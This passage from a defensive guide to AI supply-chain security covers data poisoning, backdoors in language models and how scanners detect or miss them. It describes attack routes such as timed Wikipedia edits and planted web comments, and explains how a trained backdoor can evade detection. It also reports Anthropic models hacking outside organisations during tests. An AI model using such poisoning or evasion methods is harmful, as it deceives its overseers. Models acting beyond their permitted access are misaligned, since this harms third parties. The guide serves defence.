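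The other method used timed edits. Wikipedia publishes regular snapshots of its articles and copies them in a predictable order, so an attacker could edit an article just before it was copied. Moderators might reverse the edit within minutes, but the snapshot would keep it. The researchers estimated that attackers could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way, without accounting for bans or limits on editing. They did not poison any data themselves, and they found no evidence that anyone had used the expired-domain attack on the two data sets they checked for it.

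Six of the data sets now include cryptographic hashes of their images, and the most popular download tool can check them. But three large data sets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness. In 2025, the NSA still described both attacks as viable threats.

Graf and colleagues have since examined a route that hashes cannot block: comments on ordinary web pages. A malicious comment may already be on the page when somebody first collects it. The researchers multiplied the chances of passing each step:

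$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

About 3.4% of the sampled pages had comments, 71.9% of the planted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of the pages where they survived passed the filters. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final data would therefore have to try about 190,000 pages, which automated posting could manage. The study only simulated posting, and bot protection on real sites might stop many attempts. It also used one developer's filters, and another developer's could give a different figure.

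Governments are also a plausible source of poisoned data. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) describes how the Russian-linked Pravda network placed manipulated content in open sources that developers may later collect as training data, including some language editions of Wikipedia.

Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before using a page, or giving less weight to pages where people can post without logging in. The company could go further and take advertisements only from sites that verify employers. NSA advises organisations that cannot check web-crawled data properly not to use it until better trust infrastructure exists. For a small company, a few thousand advertisements bought from a known recruiter may be better than a million free ones.

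### Recording provenance

ETSI requires Developers to document how they obtained public training data, where it came from and how they use it in the model (provision 5.2.4-2). It recommends recording at least the source, such as the web address, and the date and time of collection (5.2.4-2.1), so that a Developer can check whether a reported attack affected its data. For example, if a job site announces that attackers altered its advertisements between 3 and 9 January, a Developer can find the copies it made that week. Without dates, it would have to discard everything from the site.

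This requirement covers only public data. For other training data, ETSI requires an audit trail of how Developers manage their data sets, but only recommends naming the sources in the documentation. A company that read the standard narrowly could record the origin of every job advertisement without recording who labelled each application. The labels are the easier target for an insider, so the company should record the labeller, time and batch for each label, and every later change to it.

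The NSA recommends keeping provenance in a cryptographically signed, append-only ledger, where people can add entries but can't secretly alter old ones. Without this protection, an employee who falsified a label could also falsify the record of who did it. The ledger should store identifiers and hashes instead of whole CVs, because the company may later have to delete an applicant's data.

A ledger can be complete even when the data is bad. It may correctly show who labelled a record "interview" and when, even if the label is false. If several labellers share an account, the ledger also cannot show which of them applied the label.

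The agencies suggest asking suppliers to certify that their data contains no known compromised material. The word "known" weakens this assurance, because a supplier that has never checked its data could sign honestly. The company should therefore ask how the supplier checked and what it found. It should ask the same of whoever trained the downloaded model, and check the model's files separately.

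### Verifying files on receipt

The contractor should calculate a hash of each batch of labels and send it separately from the batch, because an attacker who intercepted an email containing both could replace both. When the batch arrives, the company calculates the hash again and rejects the batch if the two hashes differ. The company should also check that the number of records and the proportion of each label match what it expected, in case the batch was already wrong when the contractor calculated the hash.

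Hashes are less convenient for web data, because pages and pictures change for harmless reasons. Carlini and colleagues compared a 2018 download of 3.3 million images with a new download in 2023. About 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites may have resized or re-encoded many of the other 1.8 million, but a strict check would discard them all. A hash that tolerates small changes would keep more of them, but attackers can design images to fool it.

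The company can avoid most of this problem by saving its own copy of each advertisement when it first collects it. It then trains on that copy and never has to trust the website again. The copies take up storage space, and saving them may require permission from the site's owner.

### What filters can and cannot catch

Filters are good at removing duplicates, damaged files and obvious nonsense, and could probably have caught many of the gibberish documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment. Searching for phrases that nearly always go with one label works best when the phrases are fairly common. If 20% of past applicants got an interview and the invented certificate appears in 250 records, all labelled "interview", only about 50 of those records would have had that label by chance. An analyst who noticed the difference could check whether the certificate exists.

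The method works less well for rarer phrases. A phrase that appears in five records has about a 0.03% chance of having all five labelled "interview", so a million such phrases would produce about 320 false alarms. An attacker could also use a combination of common details as the trigger, such as a large university and a popular hobby. The file paths in Hu and colleagues' experiment similarly looked normal to anyone who read them. The experiment's most effective poison was a set of ordinary-looking documents that stated the hidden rule as a fact. Sample conversations showing the behaviour, which are easier to spot, worked much less well.

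General anomaly detectors, which search for records unlike the rest, have also performed poorly. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports tests of three such detectors on poisoned instructions, responses and instruction-response pairs. Most configurations found none of the poisoned examples, because they resembled normal training data.

Knowing how a data-poisoning attack works may not be enough to stop it. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur et al., 2026) tested a fine-tuning attack against 11 defences applied to the data, including a filter given a full description of the attack, and none reliably stopped it. Most of the data sets consisted entirely of poisoned examples, so the attacker had far more control than one dishonest labeller would. Audits of the finished models sometimes detected the attack, but were less successful when it used a backdoor.

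A fairly good filter might catch 90% of poisoned records and wrongly flag 1% of clean ones. It would catch 225 of the 250 poisoned records and miss 25, while flagging about 10,000 clean applications for someone to read. An attacker who expected the filter could plant 2,500 records, and 250 would get through. To let through fewer than 50 of those 2,500, the filter would have to catch more than 98%. This is why Hu and colleagues say that filters need near-perfect recall, meaning that they must catch almost every poisoned record.

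NSA calls the filtering of web-scale data a "best-effort endeavor" and does not prescribe a method. ETSI requires Developers to check and sanitise data, and to do so again when they revise a model in response to user feedback. The company should meet these requirements, since filters are cheap and stop careless attackers. But it should not treat a filter report with no detections as proof that the data is clean.

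### Restricting edits and freezing the training set

An attacker needs permission to change data in order to poison it. Far fewer people need to change the data than to read it, so the company should grant the two permissions separately. Labellers, including the contractor's, should be able to set labels only on the records assigned to them, and someone else should approve any later correction. Nobody who can edit labels should also be able to edit the ledger.

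ETSI requires Developers to keep development and model tuning in dedicated environments, with technical controls that limit each person to the access they need. Training data from non-public sources may be present only in the training and development environments. If an engineer copied the application records to a laptop to fix some dates, the company would break this rule even if the corrections were right, and it would lose track of which version was authoritative.

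When the data is ready, the company should freeze it. One way is to list the hash of every record in a single file, called a manifest, and have someone outside the data team sign it digitally. If anyone then changes a label, that record's hash no longer matches the manifest. The training software should check the signature and the hashes before it starts, and store the manifest's own hash with the finished model. The NSA similarly advises developers to abort training and audit the whole training database if it fails its certificate check.

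A signature, like a hash, protects data only from later changes, so the company should start signing data before the training set is complete. The NSA recommends signing the original data and having each person who revises it sign their revisions. The company should record any lasting change as a new entry and keep the old one so that investigators can compare them.

### Tracing and removing bad data

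Suppose a recruiter complains that weak candidates with the same certificate keep ranking first. The company searches its frozen training set for the certificate and looks up who labelled those records. It uses the stored manifest hashes to identify every model version trained on them. To test whether that labeller's records are the cause, it can fine-tune again without them and see whether the certificate still improves an applicant's rank. If it does, the poison may be in other records or in the downloaded model.

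This investigation is possible only if the company keeps the frozen data set, or can rebuild it exactly, for as long as the model is in use. To repeat the fine-tuning, the company also needs the unmodified downloaded model and the training settings.

Several defences can reduce the effect of poisoned data without identifying the records responsible. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) groups defences by whether they act before, during or after training. Those that act during or after training need access to the model's internals, and those that act after training also need a small set of data known to be clean. The company should therefore set aside, in advance, some records that trusted staff have labelled and nobody else can edit. If it waited until it had discovered an attack, it could not be confident that the set was clean.

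Adding more clean data is less reliable. The NSA suggests it to outnumber poisoned examples so that the model "forgets" them, but its guidance appeared five months before Souly and colleagues showed that 20 times more clean data did not weaken their backdoor. Adding clean data may still help against other attacks. In Draganov and colleagues' tests, the proportion of poisoned examples mattered, and 2,000 out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. A company that doesn't know which kind of attack it faces can't rely on adding clean data.

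Continued training on clean data can make a backdoor fade, but without the trigger the company cannot measure whether the backdoor is gone. "Unlearning" tries to remove the influence of particular data from a finished model, but Hershkovitz describes it as immature and costly. When the company can identify the bad records, the safest remedy is still to retrain without them from a clean starting point. This does not help if the starting point is in fact poisoned, or if the company missed enough bad records to plant the backdoor again.

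### Evidence an assessor should see

The assessor should choose some of the records to examine, because a company can prepare a few perfect examples. Ten records chosen at random from the frozen training set are enough to show whether the provenance system works in practice.

| Evidence | What the assessor should be able to do | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| List of data sources | See who can write to each one and why the company accepted it | "Public web" appears as a single source |
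| Provenance of the ten records | Trace each to a person or web address, with a date | Shared accounts, or the same date on everything |
| Log of received files | Find batches that failed a check and what happened to them | No batch has ever failed |
| Filter results | See how many records the filter flagged, and how many people read and removed | Only a total of removed records |
| Editing permissions and change log | Compare who could change labels with who did | Someone can edit both the labels and the log |
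| Signed manifest for the model on sale | Recalculate the hashes and match them to the training run | A signature dated after training began |
| Record of a removal rehearsal | See how long it took to retrain without one labeller's records | A written plan that nobody has tried |

An assessor can also ask the company to test its checks with planted records. Someone outside the data team adds 250 false but harmless records to a copy of the data, and the company runs its usual checks on the copy without knowing what to look for. If the checks find only 40, the company knows that they miss most poison of that kind. Some of the planted records should contain no unusual words, since almost any filter can catch obvious nonsense. The company should then delete the copy so that nobody trains on it by mistake.

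## Checking third-party models and software

The company starts from a model that somebody else trained. It may add an adapter, a small file of extra parameters that adjusts a model without altering the original ones. It also needs code libraries, containers (packages that bundle a program with the system software it runs on) and a computing platform, which it will probably rent. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) assembled a typical set of 48 open-source AI projects and found that it depended on 11,508 other packages, for a total of about 392 million lines of code. Nobody at the company will read that much code, so the company needs a routine set of checks and a clear idea of what each one proves.

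### Checking the downloaded model

The company should first establish who published the model by following a link from the supplier's own website, because anyone can open a repository account under a similar name. Many files on public repositories are copies of an official model that outsiders have compressed, fine-tuned or merged. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) advises users to prefer official releases and warns that popularity is not evidence of safety. If the company wants an 8-bit version, it should download the official model and compress it itself. Once the company knows who the publisher is, it knows whom to question and hold to a contract, but even a well-known publisher can be careless or employ an attacker.

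Next, the company calculates the file's hash and compares it with the one the supplier published, preferably on a different site from the download. A match shows that the file is the one the supplier released, and a valid digital signature shows that someone with the supplier's private key signed it. Neither check would reveal a backdoor that a supplier's employee planted before release, because the supplier would hash and sign the altered file.

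With some ordinary software, an outsider can go further by compiling the published source code and checking that the result matches the supplier's copy bit for bit. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that this fails for trained models because small differences in how processors schedule and round calculations build up over millions of training steps. Two runs of the same procedure therefore produce different weights. Even if the company could afford to repeat the supplier's training, a different hash would not show that the supplier had used a different procedure.

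The company should accept weights only in a format that cannot run code, such as safetensors, which stores numbers and a short description of them. This rules out Pickle files and models for the Keras library that contain Lambda layers, which are custom steps that can also run code. Newer versions of Keras have a safe mode that blocks such code. But Smith and Ingram point out that the library still loads older, vulnerable code when a file comes from version 2.12 or earlier, so an up-to-date library isn't enough. A safe format protects the computer that opens the file, but the weights can still contain a backdoor.

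A malware scan comes next. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes tampering with a model's code from tampering with its weights, and recommends malware scanners as a first defence against tampered code. A clean result means only that the scanner recognised nothing malicious. Detecting tampered weights requires a different kind of scanner, which is still experimental.

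The company then loads the model on an isolated machine with no passwords, applicants' data or internet connection, and logs every file and network address that the software tries to reach. Ranking text doesn't require login keys, so any attempt to find them would be suspicious. This test exposes malware that acts immediately and limits the damage it can do, but it would miss malware that waits a month.

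ETSI requires Developers and System Operators to re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use (provision 5.2.3-3). If the supplier reports 82% on a public reading test and a company gets 61%, the company may have the wrong version or a damaged copy, or the supplier may have exaggerated. Matching scores do not rule out a backdoor. Zeng and colleagues altered fewer than ten neurons, a model's small computing units, so that a chosen phrase made the model issue an attacker's command. One altered model still scored close to the original on tests of mathematics and computer tasks.

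Finally, the company records the model's version and hash, when and where it obtained the file, the result of each check and who approved it. If the supplier later announces that one of its releases was compromised, the company can find out in minutes whether the ranking system uses it.

### How well scanners find backdoors in weights

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic planted backdoors in language models, and the backdoors survived standard safety training. Adversarial training even made them harder to detect, as Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues note in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026). *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites specialised training that has since improved backdoor removal in some models without knowledge of the trigger. But complete removal remains unsolved, according to Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues in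 *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme. If the company suspects a downloaded model, it should replace the model instead of trying to repair it.

Several research teams have built tools to find backdoors before anyone uses the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. It has the model generate text under 510 different settings, picks out phrases that recur and adds them to ordinary questions. A phrase that abruptly changes the answers is probably a trigger. Zeng and colleagues used an AI agent to build a detector that searches a model's weights for traces of tampering.

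Other methods compare a fine-tuned model with the base model it came from. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) looks for words to which the changed weights respond unusually strongly, without running the suspect model. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) looks for words that describe the hidden behaviour.

| Method | What the inspector needs | Backdoors found | False alarms |
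|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | The model's files | 36 of 41 with a fixed reply (88%) | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Zeng and colleagues | The model's files | 32 of 35 (91.4%) | 3 of 31 clean models (9.7%) |
| Khilar | The files, the base model and about five clean fine-tuned versions | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 clean models, in a separate test |
| Petrowitsch and colleagues | The files and the base model | A telling word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings | No rate, because the method ranks words and gives no verdict |

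These results probably overstate how well the tools would work on an unknown model. With only 13 clean models tested, finding no false alarms is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 21%, at 95% confidence. Zeng and colleagues tested their detector on the kind of tampering they had developed themselves. Khilar's 14 backdoors were in models with well under a billion parameters. Petrowitsch and colleagues scored their method using words they already knew to be relevant, but a real inspector would not have those words.

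False alarms also matter more when backdoors are rare. Suppose that one downloadable model in 100 has a backdoor, and that a detector performs as well as Zeng and colleagues' did. The chance that a flagged model really has a backdoor is:

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.914}{0.01 \times 0.914 + 0.99 \times 0.097} \approx 0.09$$

About ten of every eleven flagged models would be clean. A company that can easily choose another model could tolerate this, but it would be a serious problem for a repository that removed every flagged file. For a model that passed, the chance of a backdoor would fall from 1% to about 0.1%, but only for backdoors of the kind the detector can find.

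Subtle backdoors are harder to find than fixed replies. A backdoor that made a model slightly more favourable to CVs mentioning a certain charity would produce no single output for a scanner to recognise. The trigger might not be a fixed phrase either. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose backdoor was triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts sampled from the model, only one was related to the backdoor. The experiment used simple sampling rather than Bullwinkel and colleagues' full scanner, but it casts doubt on the assumption that triggers appear readily in a model's output.

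An attacker who knows how a scanner works can train a model to evade it. Khilar did this by penalising the trace that the scanner looks for. The scanner then found none of the triggers in eight models, although every backdoor still worked. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that one evasion defeated methods that compare models' outputs or internal activity, and that others defeated methods that compare weights. The company should therefore use both kinds of method, although a capable attacker might evade both. Khilar also cites proofs that someone who constructs the weights of certain networks directly can hide a backdoor from any efficient inspection.

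Weight-based checks on adapters need to be calibrated separately for each rank, the setting that determines an adapter's size. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found that a simple weight statistic perfectly separated clean adapters from poisoned ones of the same rank, but the threshold that worked at rank 16 was useless at ranks 8 and 32. For full models, Reese and colleagues report that weight analysis works best on small models and degrades significantly on large, complex ones. Searching for the backdoor's trigger was more successful but needed much more computing power.

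### Two compromises of LiteLLM

A company that chooses its model carefully can still have its passwords stolen through a software library. In 2026, attackers twice compromised LiteLLM, an open-source library that lets a program use many language models through one interface and so often has access to the API keys for all of them.

In March, the attackers first compromised Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's build system ran without pinning it to a specific version. The compromised scanner stole the token used to publish LiteLLM, according to HackerNoon's *I Spent 48 Hours Responding to the LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*. Five days after compromising Trivy, the attackers used the token to publish two versions of LiteLLM that stole credentials. The malicious code was not in the project's public source code, as ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* reported, so a source review would have missed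 it.

Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) credits researcher Callum McMahon with discovering the malware after his computer loaded it and malfunctioned. The public Python index quarantined the compromised versions after about 45 minutes. The attack's full reach took much longer to establish. In August, *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that it may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations.

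The October attack began in May, when someone at LiteLLM accidentally put a master key in a public repository. Wang (2026) explains in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* that staff noticed and marked the key for cancellation but never cancelled it. On 10 October an attacker used the key to get owner-level access to the project's code.

LiteLLM releases normally needed approval from an account tied to a device in the company's office. That week, the company had let any two engineers approve a release instead, and the attacker used two stolen accounts to do so. The project's own release system then published version 1.107.0 with malware inside. LiteLLM discovered the malware about 80 minutes later, eleven days after the attacker first gained access.

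Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that LiteLLM is downloaded about 23 million times a week. The malware ran whenever Python started, even if the program never used LiteLLM. The bad release was available from the Python index for an hour and 44 minutes, and as a container for about two and a half hours. Containers labelled "latest" and "main-stable" also delivered it, so customers who asked for a stable version received malware.

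Checking the publisher would not have stopped either attack, because both releases came through LiteLLM's official channels. Pinning the exact version and hash of every library and container would have protected a company that already had a clean version. Waiting a few days before installing routine updates would also have worked, since others found both attacks within hours. But waiting leaves known vulnerabilities open for longer, so the company needs a faster route for urgent security fixes, which should still be tested on an isolated machine first.

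### Why ordinary software controls are not enough

Version control works well for libraries because a package manager can refuse to install two that conflict. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that no such tool enforces the links between the parts of an AI system. An adapter, for example, works properly only with the exact base model it was trained on. If an engineer updates the base model and forgets the adapter, the ranking system may keep running and return plausible but worse rankings. Ordinary software would often crash and alert someone. The company can guard against unnoticed changes by labelling every ranking with the versions of the model, adapter and system prompt that produced it.

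Renting a model over the internet gives the company even less control. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a benchmark on which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months. Customers had no way to return to the earlier version. A company that rents a model should ask for a fixed version and for notice before that version is withdrawn.

A model's ancestry can also be hard to trace. Someone may merge three models into one, and someone else may compress the result and publish it under a new name. If one of the original three turns out to contain a backdoor, no central record shows which later models inherited it. Signed build records help trace ordinary software, but Cesarano and Monperrus say existing formats cannot represent an artefact with several parents or a training process that never gives the same result twice.

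They suggest using ordinary checks for any step that gives the same result each time. For instance, the company's engineers could compress the model twice and compare the hashes. The company would then need to trust the supplier's account only for the training itself.

### A bill of materials for the ranking system

A bill of materials lists a product's components, so it can form part of the asset inventory that ETSI requires. ETSI does not prescribe a format for the inventory. It also requires tools to track, authenticate and control the versions of those assets (provision 5.2.1-2). Cesarano and Monperrus criticise existing AI bills of materials for describing components separately, so the company should also record how the components are connected.

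| Component | What to list | Links to record |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded model | Publisher, release, hash, file format, known training sources, results of checks | Its declared base model and its tokenizer, the file that splits text into tokens |
| Adapter | Author, hash, rank, training data | The exact base model it needs |
| Libraries | Name, exact version and hash | Every further package that each one installs |
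| Container | Its hash; a label such as "latest" is not enough | The container it builds on |
| Computing platform | Operator, type of processor, driver versions | The models and data it holds |
| Company's own settings | System prompt, compression method, fine-tuning run | The model version the company tested them with |

Software should generate most of this list automatically each time the company builds a release, since a list that staff update by hand will soon be wrong. The list should cover build tools as well as the finished product. For example, Trivy was not part of LiteLLM, but it had access to LiteLLM's publishing token.

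ETSI's technical specification TS 104 033, published in 2026, covers the computing platform. Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* describes its main requirements. The platform must prohibit remote access to the most powerful administrator accounts and support secure boot, which checks, before the system software starts, that nobody has altered it. AI processors that several customers share should keep each customer's work separate. The company would rely on this separation if the processor handling its applicants' CVs also ran another customer's program.

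TS 104 033 also provides for a Model Bill of Materials, a verifiable record of how a model was developed and trained. A proof function supplies evidence that the record is genuine and unaltered. If the company fine-tunes the downloaded model on such a platform, an employer could confirm which base model and training run produced the ranking system. But this evidence covers only work done on the platform, so the employer could not use it to check how the supplier originally trained the model elsewhere.

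### When a component is poorly documented

ETSI requires an AI security risk assessment and due diligence for every external component (provision 5.1.2-4). System Operators that use a model or component that is "not well-documented or secured" must be able to justify the choice in writing, for example on the grounds that no other supplier exists (5.2.3-2). Developers and System Operators must also assess the risk of using it and put controls in place to reduce that risk (5.2.3-2.1). System Operators must share the documentation with End-users in an accessible form (5.2.3-2.2).

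Suppose the supplier of the downloaded model publishes its test scores but not the sources of its training data. In a useful justification, the company would name the alternatives it considered and explain why it rejected them. In the risk assessment, it would acknowledge that every check could miss a backdoor from the original training. As controls, it could block the model's internet access, limit the model's output to a score and a short reason, and have recruiters read a random sample of low-ranked applications. It would then tell recruiters, in a plainly worded paragraph, that nobody outside the supplier knows what data the model was trained on.

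The rules leave some gaps. ETSI does not define "well-documented", so a company could decide that a model with a long description but no list of training sources qualifies, and skip the written justification. A company that does write one might satisfy the duty by saying that the model was the cheapest. The duty falls on System Operators, so a company that only develops the ranking system and leaves employers to host it could try to pass the work to them. An employer should refuse, because the company chose the model and is better placed to question its supplier. Applicants are not End-users, so these provisions do not require anyone to tell them anything.

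### What the assessor should check

The assessor should begin with a server running the ranking system. The company calculates the hash of the model on that server and lists every installed package while the assessor watches. The assessor then compares the results with the bill of materials. A package on the server that is missing from the bill of materials shows that somebody can install software without going through the checks.

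| Evidence | What it should show |
|---|---|
| Intake record for the downloaded model | The publisher, where the reference hash came from, and results dated before fine-tuning began |
| Rule on file formats, with a test | The loading software rejects a harmless Pickle file |
| Backdoor scan report | The method and its version, its known detection and false-alarm rates, and what the company did about any warning |
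| Repeated evaluations | The company's scores beside the supplier's, with an explanation of any difference |
| Build settings | Exact versions and hashes for libraries, containers and build tools |
| Platform operator's statement | Which requirements of TS 104 033 it meets, and who checked |
| File on each poorly documented component | The reasons, risks and controls, and the text that recruiters received |

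A scan report with only the result "no backdoors found" is weak evidence, because the assessor cannot tell which kinds of backdoor the scanner could have detected. The assessor can test the inventory against a real incident by asking whether any of the company's machines, including those that build and test software, ever installed LiteLLM 1.107.0. The company should be able to answer within an hour. If any did, it should also be able to show when it replaced every password and key on those machines.

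## Controlling what partners and contractors can reach

One victim of the March 2026 attack on LiteLLM was Mercor, a start-up that recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to help produce training data. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). An AI developer could have kept the malicious library off all its own machines and still lost information that Mercor held. The company in the example runs the same risk with its labelling contractor and with every other organisation that has an account on its systems or a copy of its data.

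### What the attackers took from Mercor

Mercor confirmed the breach and hired outside investigators. Lapsus$, an extortion group, then posted samples of what it said was stolen data. Mint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor* lists material from the chat service Slack, ticketing data and two videos that purportedly show contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Mercor's spokesperson did not say whether anyone had accessed or misused customers' or contractors' data.

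Biometric Update's *AI company's breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier* reports that the data stolen from Mercor appears to include identity documents and face and voice biometrics. Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes, which Mercor had not confirmed.

Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) says the attackers may have obtained developers' methods for training their models. By late April, Mercor faced at least seven class actions, according to the OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026).

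Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that information from the breach also helped outsiders use an Anthropic model that was supposed to be restricted.

A similar theft from the labelling contractor would expose applicants' CVs. It could also expose the labelling instructions, which describe what the company counts as a good application, and applicants could then write their CVs to match. The reports on Mercor concern stolen information, but an intruder at a labelling firm might also be able to change labels, which the company would find much harder to notice.

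### What each partner could do to the ranking system

The table assumes typical arrangements. The company can often give a partner less.

| Partner | What it can read | What it can change | What its compromise could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling contractor | Applications and labelling instructions | Labels | Leak CVs, or plant a backdoor through false labels |
| Cloud host | Potentially everything on its machines | Potentially the model, settings and logs | Let a thief copy or replace the model, or stop rankings for every employer |
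| Software service, such as a login provider | Account details, and any files that staff upload | Accounts and access tokens | Let an attacker sign in as a recruiter or an engineer |
| Integrator, which connects the ranking system to an employer's recruitment software | Applications and scores in transit | Connection settings, and possibly scores | Leak or rig rankings at every employer it serves |
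| Research partner, such as a university studying bias | Rankings, or the model itself if the company shares it | Usually nothing | Let a thief copy the model or learn how to manipulate it |
| Test laboratory | The model, test applications and results | Its own results | Reveal weaknesses before the company fixes them, or let a bad model pass |

The supplier of the downloaded model is not in the table because it has no connection to the company after the download. If the company rented a model over the internet instead, the supplier would receive every CV that the system ranked.

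If an employer hires the integrator directly, the company has no contract with the firm that handles all of that employer's applications. ETSI counts businesses that embed AI systems for others as System Operators, so the employer can ask the integrator itself to meet the standard's duties.

Software services are easy to overlook because they seem to have little to do with AI. Arghire (2026), in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*, reports that hackers have been stealing access tokens for AI services. A thief can use a stolen token to run models on the victim's account. If the token also gives access to the company's stored applications, the thief can read those.

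The risk grows with the number of partners. If the company has 12, and each has an independent 3% chance of a serious breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach is $1-(1-0.03)^{12}$, or about 31%. Real breaches are not independent, since partners often share suppliers, so several breaches are more likely to happen in the same week, leaving the company with fewer people free to respond to each one.

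### Due diligence before signing

ETSI requires Developers and System Operators to do a due diligence assessment of any external provider they choose to work with, but only recommends that they ensure the provider follows the standard (provision 5.1.2-7). The company could therefore discover that the labelling contractor's staff share one password, record this finding, hire the contractor anyway and still conform to that provision.

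The provision also does not list what the assessment should cover. Unlike the provision on external components, it does not mention AI-specific risks, so a check of the contractor's finances might count as due diligence. An assessor should read the questions the company asked, since a completed form alone proves very little.

The company should base its security questions on what each partner will be able to reach. A short questionnaire is enough for a newsletter service, but the labelling contractor needs a longer one that covers how quickly leavers lose their accounts, which subcontractors see the data and what happened in its last security incident. The contractor should also demonstrate some of its controls. For example, the company could pick one record and ask who opened it yesterday, which a contractor with working logs can answer in minutes.

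The LiteLLM attack suggests another question, which is whether the partner pins the versions of its own software.

### Limiting and logging access

Labellers have to read an application to judge it, but they do not need the applicant's name, photograph or email address. The company can replace these with a record number before the contractor sees the application. It can also have labellers work in a browser on its own platform, with downloads switched off. A dishonest labeller could still photograph the screen, though copying thousands of CVs that way would be slow.

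Releasing the records in batches limits the damage further. If the company releases 20,000 of its one million records at a time and withdraws each batch once it is labeled, an intruder who gets in once can reach 2% of them. An intruder who stays unnoticed for the whole project would still see everything, so batching works only alongside monitoring.

ETSI allows non-public training data only in training and development environments, so a contractor that keeps applications on its ordinary office network would put the company in breach. The contractor can avoid this by working on the company's platform. Otherwise, it needs its own dedicated environment, which the company should inspect.

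Research partners often need only the system's answers. If a Developer gives them access to these through an API (an interface for other software), ETSI requires controls against attacks through it and suggests limiting the rate of requests (5.2.2-2). With a limit of 1,000 applications a day, a university could collect 10,000 rankings in ten days, while a thief who needed a million to imitate the model would take more than two years. Article 4a of the AI Act bans the company from sharing its ethnicity data, even with a university studying ethnic bias.

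Outside testers need an environment cut off from the company's systems and from everyone else's. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked real organisations during tests run by a partner, Irregular. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines online. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* notes that, by Anthropic's account, neither firm knew this until extra monitoring revealed it. The tests ran on infrastructure separate from Anthropic's internal systems and customer data, which protected Anthropic but not outside organisations. Kobie's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since resumed testing under new security rules. Before each test, the company can have its laboratory confirm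 that an attempt to open an outside website from the test machine fails.

Each person at a partner should have a separate account with two-factor sign-in and an expiry date. ETSI does not require log analysis, but the company should analyse the logs for partner accounts and set alerts for simple oddities, such as a labeller opening 3,000 records in an hour. The partner should not be able to edit the logs.

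### The intrusion into Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026 Cathedral, a months-old security start-up, reported that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. Cathedral was working under an Anthropic programme that invites outside researchers to look for vulnerabilities. According to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026), the agents exploited third-party software for administration, sales, human resources and IT. They reached meeting transcripts, salary and job-offer details, and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

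Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of these systems. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* adds that they held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. Anthropic says Cathedral did not reach source code, model weights or customers' conversations with its models. Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. Anthropic also said in a statement that it had no evidence that anyone else had exploited the flaws (quoted in Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*).

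The two sides mostly disagree about what the intrusion means. Cathedral's draft report describes it as a wake-up call for every American company. Anthropic says that Cathedral exaggerated the national security implications and broke the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral says it accessed as little data as possible. Anthropic also points out that the 12-hour figure leaves out the days Cathedral first spent failing to break into Anthropic's own software.

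Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the draft for the Washington Post. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), Stamos thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its software vendors better, though the problem is hard everywhere. That seems fair. Keeping the weights away from the HR software appears to have worked, but the vendors' software still provided access to confidential information.

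The same intrusion would be worse for the ranking system than for Anthropic. HR software is peripheral to Anthropic's most valuable asset, its models, but employers use it to store applicants' CVs, which are the ranking system's most sensitive data.

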